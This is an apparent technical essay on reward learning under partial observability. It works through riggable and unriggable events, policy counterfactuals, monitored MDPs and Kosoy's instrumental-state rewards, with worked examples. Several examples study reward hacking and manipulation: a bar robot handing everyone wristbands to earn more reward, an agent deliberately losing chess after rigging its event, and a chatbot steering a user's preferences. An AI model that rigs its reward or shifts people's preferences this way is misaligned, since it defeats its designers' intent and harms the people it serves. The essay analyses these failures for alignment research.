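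If $X$ and $Y$ are indistinguishable, then $I_X R$ and $I_Y R$ are the same function on every possible history. A designer therefore can't reward one of them without rewarding the other equally. If the designer opens the sealed box after the run and pays 10 only when the first coin landed heads, the payment depends on the real coin, but the agent still expects 5 after each history, just as it would if the payment depended on the second coin. To make the agent treat the coins differently, the designer has to change the agent's situation, for instance by letting it see one of them.

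### The robot that gives everyone a wristband

When events are distinguishable, the designer can pick the wrong one. Armstrong and O'Rourke's robot maximises $R_a + R_d$. The designer wants it to give wristbands to guests who look adult and then serve the guests who wear them. Instead, it gives everyone a wristband.

Of the same 600 guests as before, 200 adults and 100 minors look adult. If the robot gives wristbands only to those 300, the human removes 1 wristband and adds 1, so the total stays at 300 and the robot receives 2 penalties. If the robot gives everyone a wristband, the human catches 3 of the 300 minors.

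| | Wristbands for guests who look adult | Wristbands for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Guests served | 300 | 597 |
| Penalties | 2 | 3 |
| Total reward | 298 | 594 |
| Reward per guest | 149/300 | 99/100 |
| Minors served | 99 | 297 |

The robot nearly doubles its reward and serves three times as many minors. It follows the rule about drinks perfectly, since it never serves anyone without a wristband. But the robot also hands out the wristbands, and under this reward, a wristband is a reason to serve a drink.

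Only a very large penalty would stop this. Let the penalty be $c$. If the robot gives a wristband to a guest who looks like a minor, the human removes it with probability 2/300, so the robot's expected reward is $(298 - 2c)/300$. If the robot asks for ID, it loses 1 and serves the guest with probability 1/3, so its expected reward is −2/3. Asking for ID is better only when $c$ is above 249.

### Riggable and unriggable events

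An event is unriggable if the agent can't change its probability by choosing a different policy. In symbols, for every possible history $h$ and any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$I_X^{\pi}(h) = I_X^{\pi'}(h)$$

An event is riggable if its probability depends on the agent's policy. "The guest has a wristband" is riggable, because its probability is 1/2 under one of the robot's policies and 199/200 under the other. "The guest is an adult" is unriggable. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow only unriggable events in their weighted sums, so that the agent can't shift the weight towards whichever reward is easier to earn.

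The robot can still change its own belief about the guest's age. Suppose that the guest looks adult, so that the probability is 2/3:

- If the robot gives a wristband, the probability becomes 200/299 in 299 cases out of 300 and 0 in the other.
- If it withholds the wristband, the probability becomes 99/149 in 298 cases out of 300 and 1 in the other two.
- If it asks for ID, the probability becomes 1 in two cases out of three and 0 in the third.

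The average is 2/3 each time. The average also stays the same for any other event that concerns only the starting state, because the policy cancels out of the agent's beliefs about that state and new observations don't change the average of those beliefs. In the comments on the forum post *Reward function learning*, Armstrong equates unriggability with conservation of expected evidence, the principle that someone who can predict which way the evidence will move a belief should already have moved it.

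Whether an event is unriggable depends only on its indicator, so any event indistinguishable from an unriggable one is also unriggable. For example, the robot's actions affect how the closing-time coin for a guest's age is weighted but can't make heads more probable on average.

### Paying for drinks served to adults

Armstrong and O'Rourke repair the reward by replacing "the guest has a wristband" with "the guest would have a wristband if the robot always asked for ID". They call this a policy counterfactual. Let $\pi_0$ be the default policy, here "always ask for ID", and let $I_X(\pi_0, s)$ be the probability of the original event $X$ if the world starts in state $s$ and the robot follows $\pi_0$. The new event $Y$ has the indicator

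$$I_Y(h) = \sum_s \mu(s_0 = s \mid h)\, I_X(\pi_0, s)$$

An adult who shows ID always gets a wristband, and a minor never does. So $I_X(\pi_0, s)$ is 1 for adults and 0 for minors, and $I_Y(h)$ is simply the probability that the guest is an adult. The new reward for drinks is

$$R_d' = I_{\text{drink}}\,(2 I_{\text{adult}} - 1)$$

Computing this reward doesn't require knowing the guest's age. If a guest looked adult, kept the robot's wristband and got a drink, the robot receives 2 × 200/299 − 1, or about 0.34. If the guest looked like a minor and got a drink without being given a wristband, the robot loses about as much.

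Giving everyone a wristband and serving everyone who keeps it now earns nothing. Of the 597 drinks, 300 go to adults and 297 to minors, and the 3 penalties cancel the difference. The best policy is to give wristbands to guests who look adult and then serve each guest who is more likely to be an adult than a minor. Of the 300 guests who look adult, the robot serves 200 adults and 99 minors. It also serves the one adult to whom the human gives a wristband. After 2 penalties, the total is 201 − 99 − 2 = 100, or 1/6 per guest.

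The robot still serves 99 minors, because asking for ID would reduce its reward overall. The repair removes only the reason to hand out wristbands dishonestly. The robot may still have an incentive to learn a guest's age. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns about this kind of incentive, using the example of an agent that forcibly interrogates people to find out what they want.

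### What the repair depends on

The indicator has to come from the same probabilities that the agent uses. Suppose the designer assumes half the guests are adults, while the robot knows that 80% are. For a guest who looks adult, the designer's formula gives 2/3, but the robot's own probability is 8/9. If the robot asks for ID, the formula will give 1 with probability 8/9, so the robot can expect to raise the indicator from 2/3 to 8/9, which makes the event riggable. If we leave out the human's checks and the penalty for asking, the robot gains 8/9 − 1/3 = 5/9 by asking for ID, compared with only 1/9 under the correct formula.

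Using the agent's own estimate, as Armstrong and O'Rourke advise, removes this incentive but doesn't make the estimate correct. The robot never observes most guests' ages, so if it starts with a wrong estimate of how common adults are, its rewards won't correct that estimate.

The default policy also has to suit the purpose, although it doesn't need a high expected reward. Always asking for ID, on both turns, has an expected reward of −1 under the original reward, but it works as a default because it gives wristbands to exactly the right guests. If the default policy gave everyone a wristband, $I_Y$ would be 1 for adults and 0.99 for minors. That event would be just as unriggable, but it would give the robot a reward of at least 0.98 for every drink, even one for a guest it knew to be a minor.

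The policy counterfactual also ignores the actual wristbands, except as evidence of age. If the venue's staff cut off a drunk adult's wristband to stop the robot from serving them, the robot would still get a reward of 1 for serving that guest a drink. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say the method is unsuitable when people want to control the agent through the event itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* makes the same objection about corrections to an agent's reward, since the agent may ignore a correction that people would not have made under the default policy.

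For such cases, Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a second repair that uses the human's checks. The robot gains 1 for serving an adult the human checked and loses 1 for serving a minor the human checked. The robot can't affect the guest's age or the human's choice of whom to check, so both events are unriggable. A guest with a wristband may be a checked adult but can't be a checked minor, so serving that guest has a positive expected reward, however small. Serving a guest without a wristband has a negative expected reward, because that guest may be a checked minor but can't be a checked adult. The robot therefore serves exactly the guests who have wristbands, and it has no reason to give out more of them.

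### The child who asks a parent

Being unriggable doesn't rule out every kind of manipulation. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a stricter property for agents that learn which reward function is right. Such an agent learns by a rule the paper calls a "process", which gives a probability for each reward function after each complete history, much as an indicator does for an event.

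In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which it should be. The answer settles the matter. Being a banker is easier, so the reward is 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". Whether the child can manipulate the answer depends on what it believes about its parents:

| The child's belief | Probability of "banker" from the mother | From the father | Learning process |
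|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on which world the agent is in, and the agent's actions at most help it find out which world that is. The child's learning process is uninfluenceable if the parents agree, because the child discovers the same fact whichever parent it asks.

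If all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the right career isn't a fact about the world. Consider the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother, the child becomes certain that "banker" is right, so it must be right in this world. By the same reasoning, if the child asks the father, "doctor" must be right. They can't both be right, so the child partly determines the right career by choosing whom to ask. But this choice doesn't change the odds, so the process is unriggable.

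With the third belief, the child chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask, and it will even give up reward to do so. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet by either standard alone, asking the father would have been better by 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to lose reward by every standard. For any riggable process, some reassignment of the reward functions makes the agent do so.

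They also trained agents on a small grid, where the father was nearer than the mother and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent that had asked neither parent gave each career a probability of 1/2. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask and to go straight to the banker's money. It calculated its reward as 10/2 − 0.1 = 4.9, but by the parents' standard the reward was −0.1.

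When all four pairs of answers were equally likely, the agent asked the father because he was closer, and expected a reward of 5.2. If the mother's answer was the one that should count, the agent's true average reward was 2.45, because it pursued the wrong career half the time. An agent that used her answer as its standard walked further and averaged 5.0. The forum post *rigged reward learning* describes the same incentive for a household robot whose owner will arrive in an hour and is equally likely to choose cooking or tidying. The robot can flip the switch at random now and gain an hour's work without changing the odds.

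### The coin and the button

A coin can show how an unriggable event goes wrong, and what this has to do with indistinguishability. Suppose that a coin already lies under a cover. An agent is about to play chess, always as white, and may first press a button. Consider two events:

- "Heads": the coin landed heads.
- "Reversed heads": the coin landed heads and the agent didn't press the button, or it landed tails and the agent did.

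If the agent never sees the coin, both events have an indicator of 1/2 on every complete history, so they are indistinguishable. Let the reward be 1 if the event happens and white then wins, or if the event does not happen and white does not win. With either event, the agent's expected reward is 1/2 however it plays, and the button makes no difference.

In Armstrong and colleagues' version, the coin also decides whether the agent plays white (heads) or black (tails), so the agent learns how the coin landed. If it has pressed the button and then plays white, the indicator of "heads" is 1 and that of "reversed heads" is 0. The agent can therefore distinguish the two events, so it matters which one the designer chooses.

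If the reward uses "heads", the agent always wants its own side to win, but if it uses "reversed heads", pressing the button makes the agent want its own side to lose. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent wins half its games when it tries and can always lose when it wants to, pressing the button raises its expected reward from 1/2 to 1.

Yet "reversed heads" is unriggable. Its probability is 1/2 before the coin is visible, whether or not the agent presses the button, and the agent can't change it afterwards. Unriggability fixes how often the agent wants white to win, but the agent can still arrange to want this when it is playing black.

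### From unriggable to uninfluenceable

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent's average belief about which world it is in can't depend on its policy. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process, on a possibly larger set of worlds, that leaves the probability of every observation unchanged. The two processes have the same average reward function after every complete history, so the same policies are best for both.

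Averages can match even when the reward functions look strange. For the child with four equally likely pairs of answers, Armstrong and colleagues use these rewards:

| World | Reward function | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents say "banker" | 3/2 banker − 1/2 doctor | 14.5 |
| The parents disagree | 1/2 banker + 1/2 doctor | 5.5 |
| Both parents say "doctor" | 3/2 doctor − 1/2 banker | −3.5 |

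After the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in a world where the father agrees or one where he doesn't. The average is (14.5 + 5.5)/2 = 10, as before. After she says "doctor", the average is (5.5 − 3.5)/2 = 1.

In this case, the designer could more simply replace the second belief in the earlier table with the first, because a child that can ask only one parent can't tell a world where the parents answer independently from one where they agree.

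The same construction works for the coin, and it shows that the theorem gives little protection. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the first, the coin shows heads if the agent leaves the button alone and tails if it presses. In the second, the results are reversed. An agent that plays once sees heads half the time whether or not it presses, just as with an ordinary coin. But "reversed heads" is now a fact the agent can't influence, because it is true in the first world and false in the second. The process is now uninfluenceable, but the agent still presses the button and loses on purpose.

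The designer knows that the button doesn't turn the coin over. The earlier forum post *Uninfluenceable learning agents* builds such knowledge into its definition. It lets the designer switch only to a counterfactually equivalent model, which even several agents sharing a world couldn't tell apart from the original. If one agent pressed the button and another didn't, they would see the same face of a real coin but opposite faces in the invented worlds. "Reversed heads" therefore remains influenceable under this stricter definition.

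### Why the gap is unstable

Armstrong argued in 2021 that an unriggable but influenceable process is unlikely to stay unriggable, because it depends on a coincidence. In this example, the child's two parents must be equally likely to say "banker". If the child reads the mother's diary and then thinks she will say "banker" with probability 0.8, while the father's probability is still 1/2, it can make "banker" more likely by asking her, so the process has become riggable. If the child knew that its parents agreed, the diary would change both probabilities to 0.8, and the choice of parent still wouldn't matter.

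The coin behaves the same way. Suppose the agent gets a blurred glimpse of it before deciding whether to press the button, and now gives heads a probability of 0.8. "Heads" has this probability whatever the agent does, but "reversed heads" has a probability of 0.8 if the agent doesn't press the button and 0.2 if it does.

This is a reason to prefer uninfluenceable events even when an unriggable one is sufficient according to the model. The argument doesn't prove that the gap always closes, since some evidence would keep the balance, such as a letter that raises the probability of "banker" from both parents by the same amount. If the model lists everything the agent can observe, no diary will turn up, but the designer is then relying on that list being complete, which is hard to guarantee.

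### Whether there is a fact to learn

An agent can still learn the wrong reward from an uninfluenceable process. *Reward function learning* points out that "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable, and so is a reward that never changes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences once and then keeps to them. If the patient approved of unhealthy habits of thought at the start, the chatbot may go on encouraging them, even if he would later have come to question them. Rewarding a system for what people want at each moment can instead encourage it to change what they want. In another example, the system gets a reward of −100 for first showing a man conspiracy theories, but he then becomes a believer, and it gets 100 each time it shows him more.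 Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. They find that each either encourages unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

The guest's age is fixed before the robot acts, but it is less clear that a person's preferences are. Armstrong argues in the discussion of *Reward function learning* that asking people what they want also helps them form new preferences, and that nobody can cleanly separate this from manipulating them. One reader replies that the agent doesn't need to predict such changes, because it can act on its best current guess and accept corrections. Under *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, another commenter argues that people's values are already implicit in how their brains work, which would make them a fact to discover. The reply is that this may be true of everyday wishes, but that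 coherent views about the long-run future exist only after a person has reflected on them. If that is right, the designer can't define the reward by a starting state that already settles those views, and an agent that takes part in the reflection helps to decide its own reward.

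## Rewarding a state the agent does not observe

A guest's age is fixed before the wristband robot acts, but in most runs the robot never learns it. A designer who cares about a hidden fact like this can replace the reward with its expected value, allow only rewards that some experiment could estimate, or occasionally show the agent its true reward. The designer can also state the goal in terms of the hidden fact and rely on the agent's world model.

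### Replacing the reward with its expected value

The robot's repaired reward already works this way, since it scores each drink according to the probability that the guest is an adult. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) examines what such a replacement changes. In one example, Alice, who lives in Dominica, donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She will probably never see the result, so what she values depends on a state she doesn't observe.

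The agent can calculate the expected value of a hidden reward from its belief state, as in Kaelbling and colleagues' function $\rho$. Averaging this expected value over the histories that a policy can produce gives the policy's original expected reward. Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value therefore leaves every policy's value unchanged, and the same policies are best.

But the replacement can change an agent's regret. Regret is the difference in expected reward between an agent that knows from the start which environment it is in and one that doesn't. Researchers use it to judge learning methods. If the average regret per turn shrinks towards zero as the agent plans further ahead, the agent can learn what it needs to know.

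Kosoy gives an example where it never shrinks. The starting state has a reward of 1/2, the good state 1 and the bad state 0, and all three look the same to the agent. The agent can go left or right. In one possible environment, left always leads to the good state and right to the bad one, and in the other the directions are swapped. Mistakes do no lasting damage, because one correct move always brings the agent to the good state.

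If the two environments are equally likely, the agent expects 1/2 on every turn, whatever it does. An agent that knew the environment would get 1 on every turn after the start, so the regret is 0 on the starting turn and 1/2 on each turn after that. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the total regret is

$$\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) - \frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)} = \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

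For $\gamma = 0.9$, the informed agent gets 9.5 and the uninformed one gets 5, which leaves a regret of 4.5.

Now replace the reward with its expected value. This is 1/2 after every history, so the informed agent also gets 5 and the regret is 0. The informed agent still knows where each move leads, but the new reward uses the probabilities of an agent that doesn't. (These totals require the two environments to be equally likely, which Kosoy doesn't state. If one has a probability of 0.8, the agent should bet on it, and the replacement reduces the average regret on each later turn from 0.2 to 0.)

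A designer who measured regret after the replacement would conclude that the agent had nothing left to learn, even though it does no better than chance. The replacement is still sound for choosing actions, because no agent with the same observations and prior could choose better. Kosoy also notes that the expected reward can be a much more complicated function than the original, so a general-purpose learning method may need far more computation to maximise it.

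### Rewards on instrumental states

In the unlearnable example, the good and bad states have different rewards, but the agent could never observe any difference between them. Kosoy rules such cases out by defining the reward on instrumental states, which contain only predictions of future observations. She defines these states recursively by the number of turns left. With no turns left, there is only one instrumental state. With $n+1$ turns left, an instrumental state gives, for each action, the probability of each observation and the $n$-turn instrumental state that follows each possible observation.

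The good and bad states have the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward. This also rules out a reward for only one of the two sealed coins.

Merging states that look alike isn't enough, because mixtures of different states can look alike too, as they do in the eight-state model. Suppose an agent can press a left or a right button once, after which a lamp lights or stays dark. Let $x$ be the probability that the lamp lights after the left button, and $y$ the probability that it lights after the right. Each instrumental state is then a point $(x, y)$ in a square. At the corner (1, 1), both buttons light the lamp, and at (1, 0) only the left one does.

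A square is not a simplex, a shape in which every point is a mixture of the corners in exactly one way, such as a line segment or a triangle. The centre of the square is an even mixture of (0, 0) and (1, 1), but also of (0, 1) and (1, 0). An agent that presses one button can't tell these two lotteries apart, so they need the same expected reward:

$$R(0,0) + R(1,1) = R(0,1) + R(1,0)$$

In general, the reward for a mixture of instrumental states must be the same mixture of their rewards. Functions with this property are called affine, and on the square they have the form $R(x,y) = c + \alpha x + \beta y$. A reward of 1 when the buttons agree and 0 when they differ is not affine, because the left side of the equation would be 2 and the right side 0. With only one button, the instrumental states would form a line segment and this constraint would disappear.

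### Experiments that estimate the reward

Kosoy proves that every continuous, affine reward can be estimated by an experiment. An experiment is a policy that is certain to stop in any environment, together with a rule that turns the resulting history into a number. On average, this number equals the reward of the instrumental state in which the experiment began. Conversely, every experiment with bounded results defines a continuous, affine reward.

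The reward $(1 + x - y)/2$, for example, is highest when only the left button works. To estimate it, the agent tosses a fair coin to choose which button to press. For the left button, it records 1 if the lamp lights up and 0 otherwise, and for the right button it records the reverse. The average result is $x/2 + (1-y)/2$, which equals the reward. A single result is always 0 or 1, so it may be far from the reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, Kosoy's general construction may produce single results as low as −2 or as high as 2.

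A reward is continuous if environments that behave alike for long enough have nearly the same reward. Suppose the reward is 1 if a lamp never lights up and 0 if it ever does. This reward is not continuous. If the lamp first lights up on turn 1,000,000 in one environment and never lights up in another, the two behave alike for 999,999 turns, but their rewards differ by 1. The difference stays the same however long the wait is. An experiment that has to stop also can't establish that the lamp will never light up.

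The experiment may destroy what it measures. In another of Kosoy's examples, an agent that wants paperclips uses levers to control machinery inside a closed box of scrap metal. The agent can open a shutter to see the shape of the metal, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the shape. So the agent has to keep the shutter closed most of the time to have any paperclips.

Looking once can nearly double an agent's expected reward. Suppose one of two lever settings makes a paperclip and the other turns it back into scrap, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It gets 1 for each turn that ends with a paperclip in the box, and opening the shutter takes a turn and ruins the contents. Over 100 turns, an agent that never looks expects a total reward of 50. One that tries a setting, looks once and then uses the right setting expects 1/2 + 0 + 98 = 98.5, which is 1.5 less than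 if it had known the right setting from the start. It earns 98 of that reward on turns when it doesn't see what is in the box.

Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on both the instrumental state and the history so far. These cover more cases, but an agent that forgets its history may never be able to estimate them again. Also, for any policy, we can define a reward of this kind that the agent maximises by following it, so maximising such a reward doesn't make a policy intelligent. Rewards on complete histories, like the robot's, have the same weakness.

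### How quickly the agent can learn

Kosoy proves a limit on regret for agents that observe the state but don't know how much reward it gives. For example, a robot that has to sort balls by weight can see which are gold and which are silver, but it doesn't know its reward until it runs an experiment to find out which metal is heavier.

The limit depends on four things:

- how much total reward the agent can lose by being in a bad state instead of a good one
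- how long the experiment takes on average, in the worst case
- how complex the set of possible reward functions is, by two measures of dimension
- how far ahead the agent plans, which depends on the discount factor

The first of these must be finite, which rules out traps (mistakes that the agent can never recover from). The average regret per turn then shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, roughly in proportion to the cube root of $1-\gamma$, or to the square root when the agent always sees its reward. If $1-\gamma$ is one millionth, the average regret is 0.01 in the first case and 0.001 in the second, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

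A rough calculation gives the same rate. Suppose the agent uses $k$ of $N$ turns for experiments. It loses up to $k$ in reward during those turns, and its estimates are still off by about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so it loses about $N/\sqrt{k}$ more over the remaining turns. The two losses balance when $k$ is about $N^{2/3}$, and the loss per turn is then about $N^{-1/3}$. If experiments did not reduce reward, there would be no first loss.

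### Rewards that the agent sees only sometimes

The designer can show the agent the true reward on some turns instead of leaving it to find its own experiment. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot whose owner praises it for washing dishes and scolds it for spilling water. When the owner is out, the robot gets no feedback, but spilling water is just as bad.

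The model has two parts, an environment that produces a reward on every turn and a monitor that determines whether the agent sees it. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards, so the agent may have to press a button or pay a fee to see the environment's reward. Unlike in a POMDP, the agent always sees the state of both parts, and only the environment's reward may be hidden. The agent aims to maximise the sum of both rewards, including environment rewards it never sees.

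The wristband robot shows how much difference it makes to count rewards the agent does not observe. Its original reward penalised only the mistakes that a human caught, so the penalty had to be above 249 before the robot would ask guests who looked like minors for ID. Suppose instead that the reward subtracts $c$ for every wrong wristband, whether or not anyone notices. Of 300 guests who look like minors, 200 are minors. Giving all 300 a wristband then earns $298 - 200c$, while asking them all for ID earns $-200$, so any $c$ above 2.49 is enough to make the robot ask.

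An agent can still choose badly if it misinterprets a missing reward. In one of Parisi and colleagues' examples, the agent moves between three places, A, B and C. A round trip between A and B brings rewards of −10 and +2, and one between B and C brings −1 and +1. The agent can ask to see its reward without penalty. If it counts unseen rewards as 0, it goes back and forth between A and B and asks only on the move that brings +2. It counts a gain of 2 per round trip but actually loses 8.

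They compared five ways of handling missing rewards on a grid of nine squares. Reaching the goal pays 1, penalty squares cost 10, and monitoring costs 0.2 per turn. In two of the tasks, the agent can ask for monitoring on any turn. In the third, it has to walk to a button to turn monitoring on or off. They ran each method 100 times for 10,000 steps, and it always settled on the same policy:

| Treatment of an unseen reward | Goal only | Goal and penalties | Penalties and button |
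|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | Suboptimal | Suboptimal | Suboptimal |
| Skip the update | Suboptimal | Suboptimal | Suboptimal |
| Learn the two kinds of reward separately and maximise their sum | Optimal | Optimal | Suboptimal |
| Learn them separately and put the environment first | Optimal | Optimal | Suboptimal |
| Estimate it from rewards seen earlier | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

The agent that counts unseen rewards as 0 uses monitoring at the goal, because the reward it sees there, 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 after the deduction for monitoring, is more than 0. It also crosses penalty squares unmonitored, since it counts the unseen penalties as 0. The agent that skips updates when the reward is unseen learns only from monitored turns, so it uses monitoring all the way, despite the deduction. Estimating the unseen reward works because the agent can see which square it is on and remembers the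 reward it got there before.

Parisi and colleagues prove that this last method finds an optimal policy if the agent can keep returning to every state, every environment reward is visible in some circumstances, and the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing. They don't claim that all three conditions are necessary. The agent still learns more slowly than one that always sees its reward, taking up to twice as long in these tasks when the rewards are noisy.

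A later paper, *Beyond Optimism* (2024), gives an example where monitoring is useful only during learning. The best policy is to walk to the rightmost cell and collect a reward there with the monitor off. But to learn that the reward is there, the agent must first turn the monitor on, which reduces its total reward.

Showing the agent its reward can also change which events it can tell apart. Cao and Guo point out in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes With Reward Information* that a reward the agent sees on each turn is evidence about the hidden state. If the designer opens the sealed box and gives the agent a reward of 10 when the first coin shows heads, the agent learns how that coin landed. If the agent has another decision to make afterwards, the two coins are no longer indistinguishable, so the designer has to add the reward to the model's observations and run the test again.

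### When some rewards are never visible

If the agent never sees the reward for some action, it has no data from which to estimate that reward. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, consider all the models that the agent can't distinguish from the true one. These have the same states, transitions and monitor, and differ only in rewards that the monitor never shows. The agent then plans as if each of these rewards were as low as possible.

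In one example, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees which. An agent that assumes the worst goes up, so it misses the treasure whenever the treasure is there. If the snake is worth −1, the gold 0.5 and the treasure 1, an agent that maximises expected reward should go left whenever it gives the treasure a probability above 3/4. Assuming the worst suits a designer who has no basis for assigning that probability.

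The assumption can also be too pessimistic to be useful. Suppose one of two actions always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the monitor never shows either reward. If the agent assumes both give 0, all policies look equally good to it, even one that takes the wrong action forever. An agent that knows exactly one of the actions gives 1 can choose between them with equal probability each turn and expect 1/2 per turn, whichever action is rewarded.

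An agent that is pessimistic while learning may also give up on a reward that is merely hard to see. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore have the agent alternate between two modes. In one, it assumes the worst about rewards it has never seen and is optimistic about those it has seen only a few times. In the other, it looks for rewards it hasn't seen. They prove that the number of steps needed to get close to the best worst-case policy grows only polynomially, even if some rewards stay hidden for good. On more than 48 benchmarks, their method learned faster than the earlier methods.

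*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) replaces the table of past rewards with function approximation, which lets the agent estimate a reward from similar cases. Parisi and colleagues had already described why this might be useful. Even if the household robot's owner never watches it water the plants, the robot could learn from doing the dishes that spilling water is bad. This depends on the two spills being alike to the owner, which the robot can't check because it never observes the reward for a spill beside the plants.

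### Keeping the goal on the hidden state

A designer can also give the agent a goal about hidden states and let it use its model to pursue that goal. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows how much an agent needs to know to succeed at a wide range of such goals. He considers worlds with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and agents whose probability of success at each goal is more than half of the best possible. He proves that we can estimate the probability of every transition between hidden states by giving such an agent many goals and watching its first moves, even if all the states look the same.

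To illustrate the method, suppose a machine tosses a coin every turn, the coin lands heads 30% of the time, and the agent never sees it. The agent achieves its goal if it presses the left button and then gets at most $k$ heads in the next 100 tosses, or if it presses the right button and gets more than $k$. The buttons don't affect the coin, so the agent's first move is a bet on the number of heads. An agent that always makes the better bet presses right for every $k$ up to 29, and left from 30 onwards. We can infer from this switching point that the probability of heads is about 0.3.

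Cifuentes uses goals of this kind for every state and action. After the first move, the agent can act at random without knowing when it is in the state in question, because it will eventually return there as often as the goal requires. The error of our estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits the goal requires.

The agent may therefore achieve a goal without knowing it, just as it never learns whether it won its bet on the coin. Cifuentes finds this odd and notes that the problem goes away if we state the goals in terms of observations. But then the agent no longer has to know the hidden world. He also warns that the theorem may fail if the agent has to hurry, since moving at random would no longer be the best way to reach a state.

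This is consistent with Kosoy's unlearnable example, where the agent can't find out which move leads to the good state. Cifuentes's theorem assumes an agent that already succeeds and shows what it must know, not how it came to know it. In Kosoy's example, an agent that moves at random reaches the good state exactly half as often as the best policy does, which is just short of what the theorem requires. To do better in whichever environment it is in, an agent needs information that its observations can't provide, so the designer has to build it in.

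Even when the observations contain the information, extracting it can take a very long time. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* cites the known result that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows exponentially with the length of the run. Relying on the model therefore makes the most sense when the designer has good independent evidence for it, such as a physical inspection of the coin.

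### Should a reward depend only on what can be checked?

Kosoy argues that states are only labels in a model, and that it makes no sense to reward one label over another if the difference has no observable consequences. She compares this to caring whether a Flying Spaghetti Monster exists when the world would be the same either way.

People value outcomes they will never learn of, and Kosoy's rule allows for this because it requires only that some experiment could estimate the outcome. For example, Alice wants her donation to save a life, and she would not be satisfied with a convincing letter claiming that it had. Her preference fits the rule because she could in principle travel to Africa and find out, even if she never does.

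John Wentworth goes further in a 2020 forum post, *The Pointers Problem*, arguing that human values are a function of the hidden variables in people's models of the world. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from two possible worlds and asks which is better. One world has a genocide in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it. The person ranks the two worlds equally, although they would much prefer the one without the genocide. An AI trained on these rankings would learn to satisfy the person's impressions instead of their values.

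This is a strong argument against rewarding what a person happens to see, but a weaker one against Kosoy, since an experiment could uncover the genocide. The two views differ only where no experiment is possible. Wentworth himself raises such a case, in which someone wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, the hidden variable in this person's model corresponds to nothing in the world, and it's unclear what an AI serving them should do.

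Facts about the past are harder to dismiss. If a letter burned before anyone read it and left no trace of its contents, no experiment can now show whether it contained an apology. It still either contained one or didn't, and the person it was addressed to may care which. Kosoy's rule therefore looks too narrow as an account of what people may reasonably value. It is easier to defend as a condition for learning, since her example shows that an agent can't learn to pursue a difference that never affects its observations.

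### When the agent is destroyed

Kosoy admits that her rule has trouble with an agent's own destruction. She imagines a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its body. The bullets destroy the robot, so it receives no more observations. If we represent this by a special observation that repeats forever, every way of being destroyed leads to the same instrumental state and so has the same reward. The robot would then have as much reason to block bullets that will pass through it and kill the person as to block bullets it can stop.

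She discusses three ways around this. One is to assume that after the robot is destroyed, it can still observe the world but can't act. The person's survival would then affect the robot's observations, but she considers this too fragile to rely on. Another is to allow hidden rewards after all, with many "dead" states that look the same but have different rewards. The robot can then make a sensible sacrifice if its model is right, but there is no longer any guarantee that it can learn.

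Kosoy's preferred option adds an adviser. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a limit on regret for an agent that may face traps but can occasionally let an external adviser choose an action. An adviser who knows that blocking the bullets would save the person could supply what the robot can't learn by experiment. Rewards in dead states could then be arbitrary, while rewards during the agent's life would still depend only on instrumental states. Kosoy thinks a limit on regret is plausible under these conditions but leaves the proof to future work.

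### Carrying a reward over to a new model

A reward defined on hidden states also depends on the model that contains those states. If the agent replaces its model with a better one, the new model may not contain them. Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He looks for a mapping between the two models' states that makes the models behave as similarly as possible, and uses it to transfer the utility function to the new model. This criterion is related to bisimulation but less strict.

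Such a translation can swap indistinguishable events. If both models contain the two fair coins and the lamp, swapping the coins doesn't change how either model behaves, so the translation could turn a reward for the first coin into a reward for the second. The agent's expected reward would stay the same, but a designer who intends to open the box and look at the first coin would be rewarding the wrong event.

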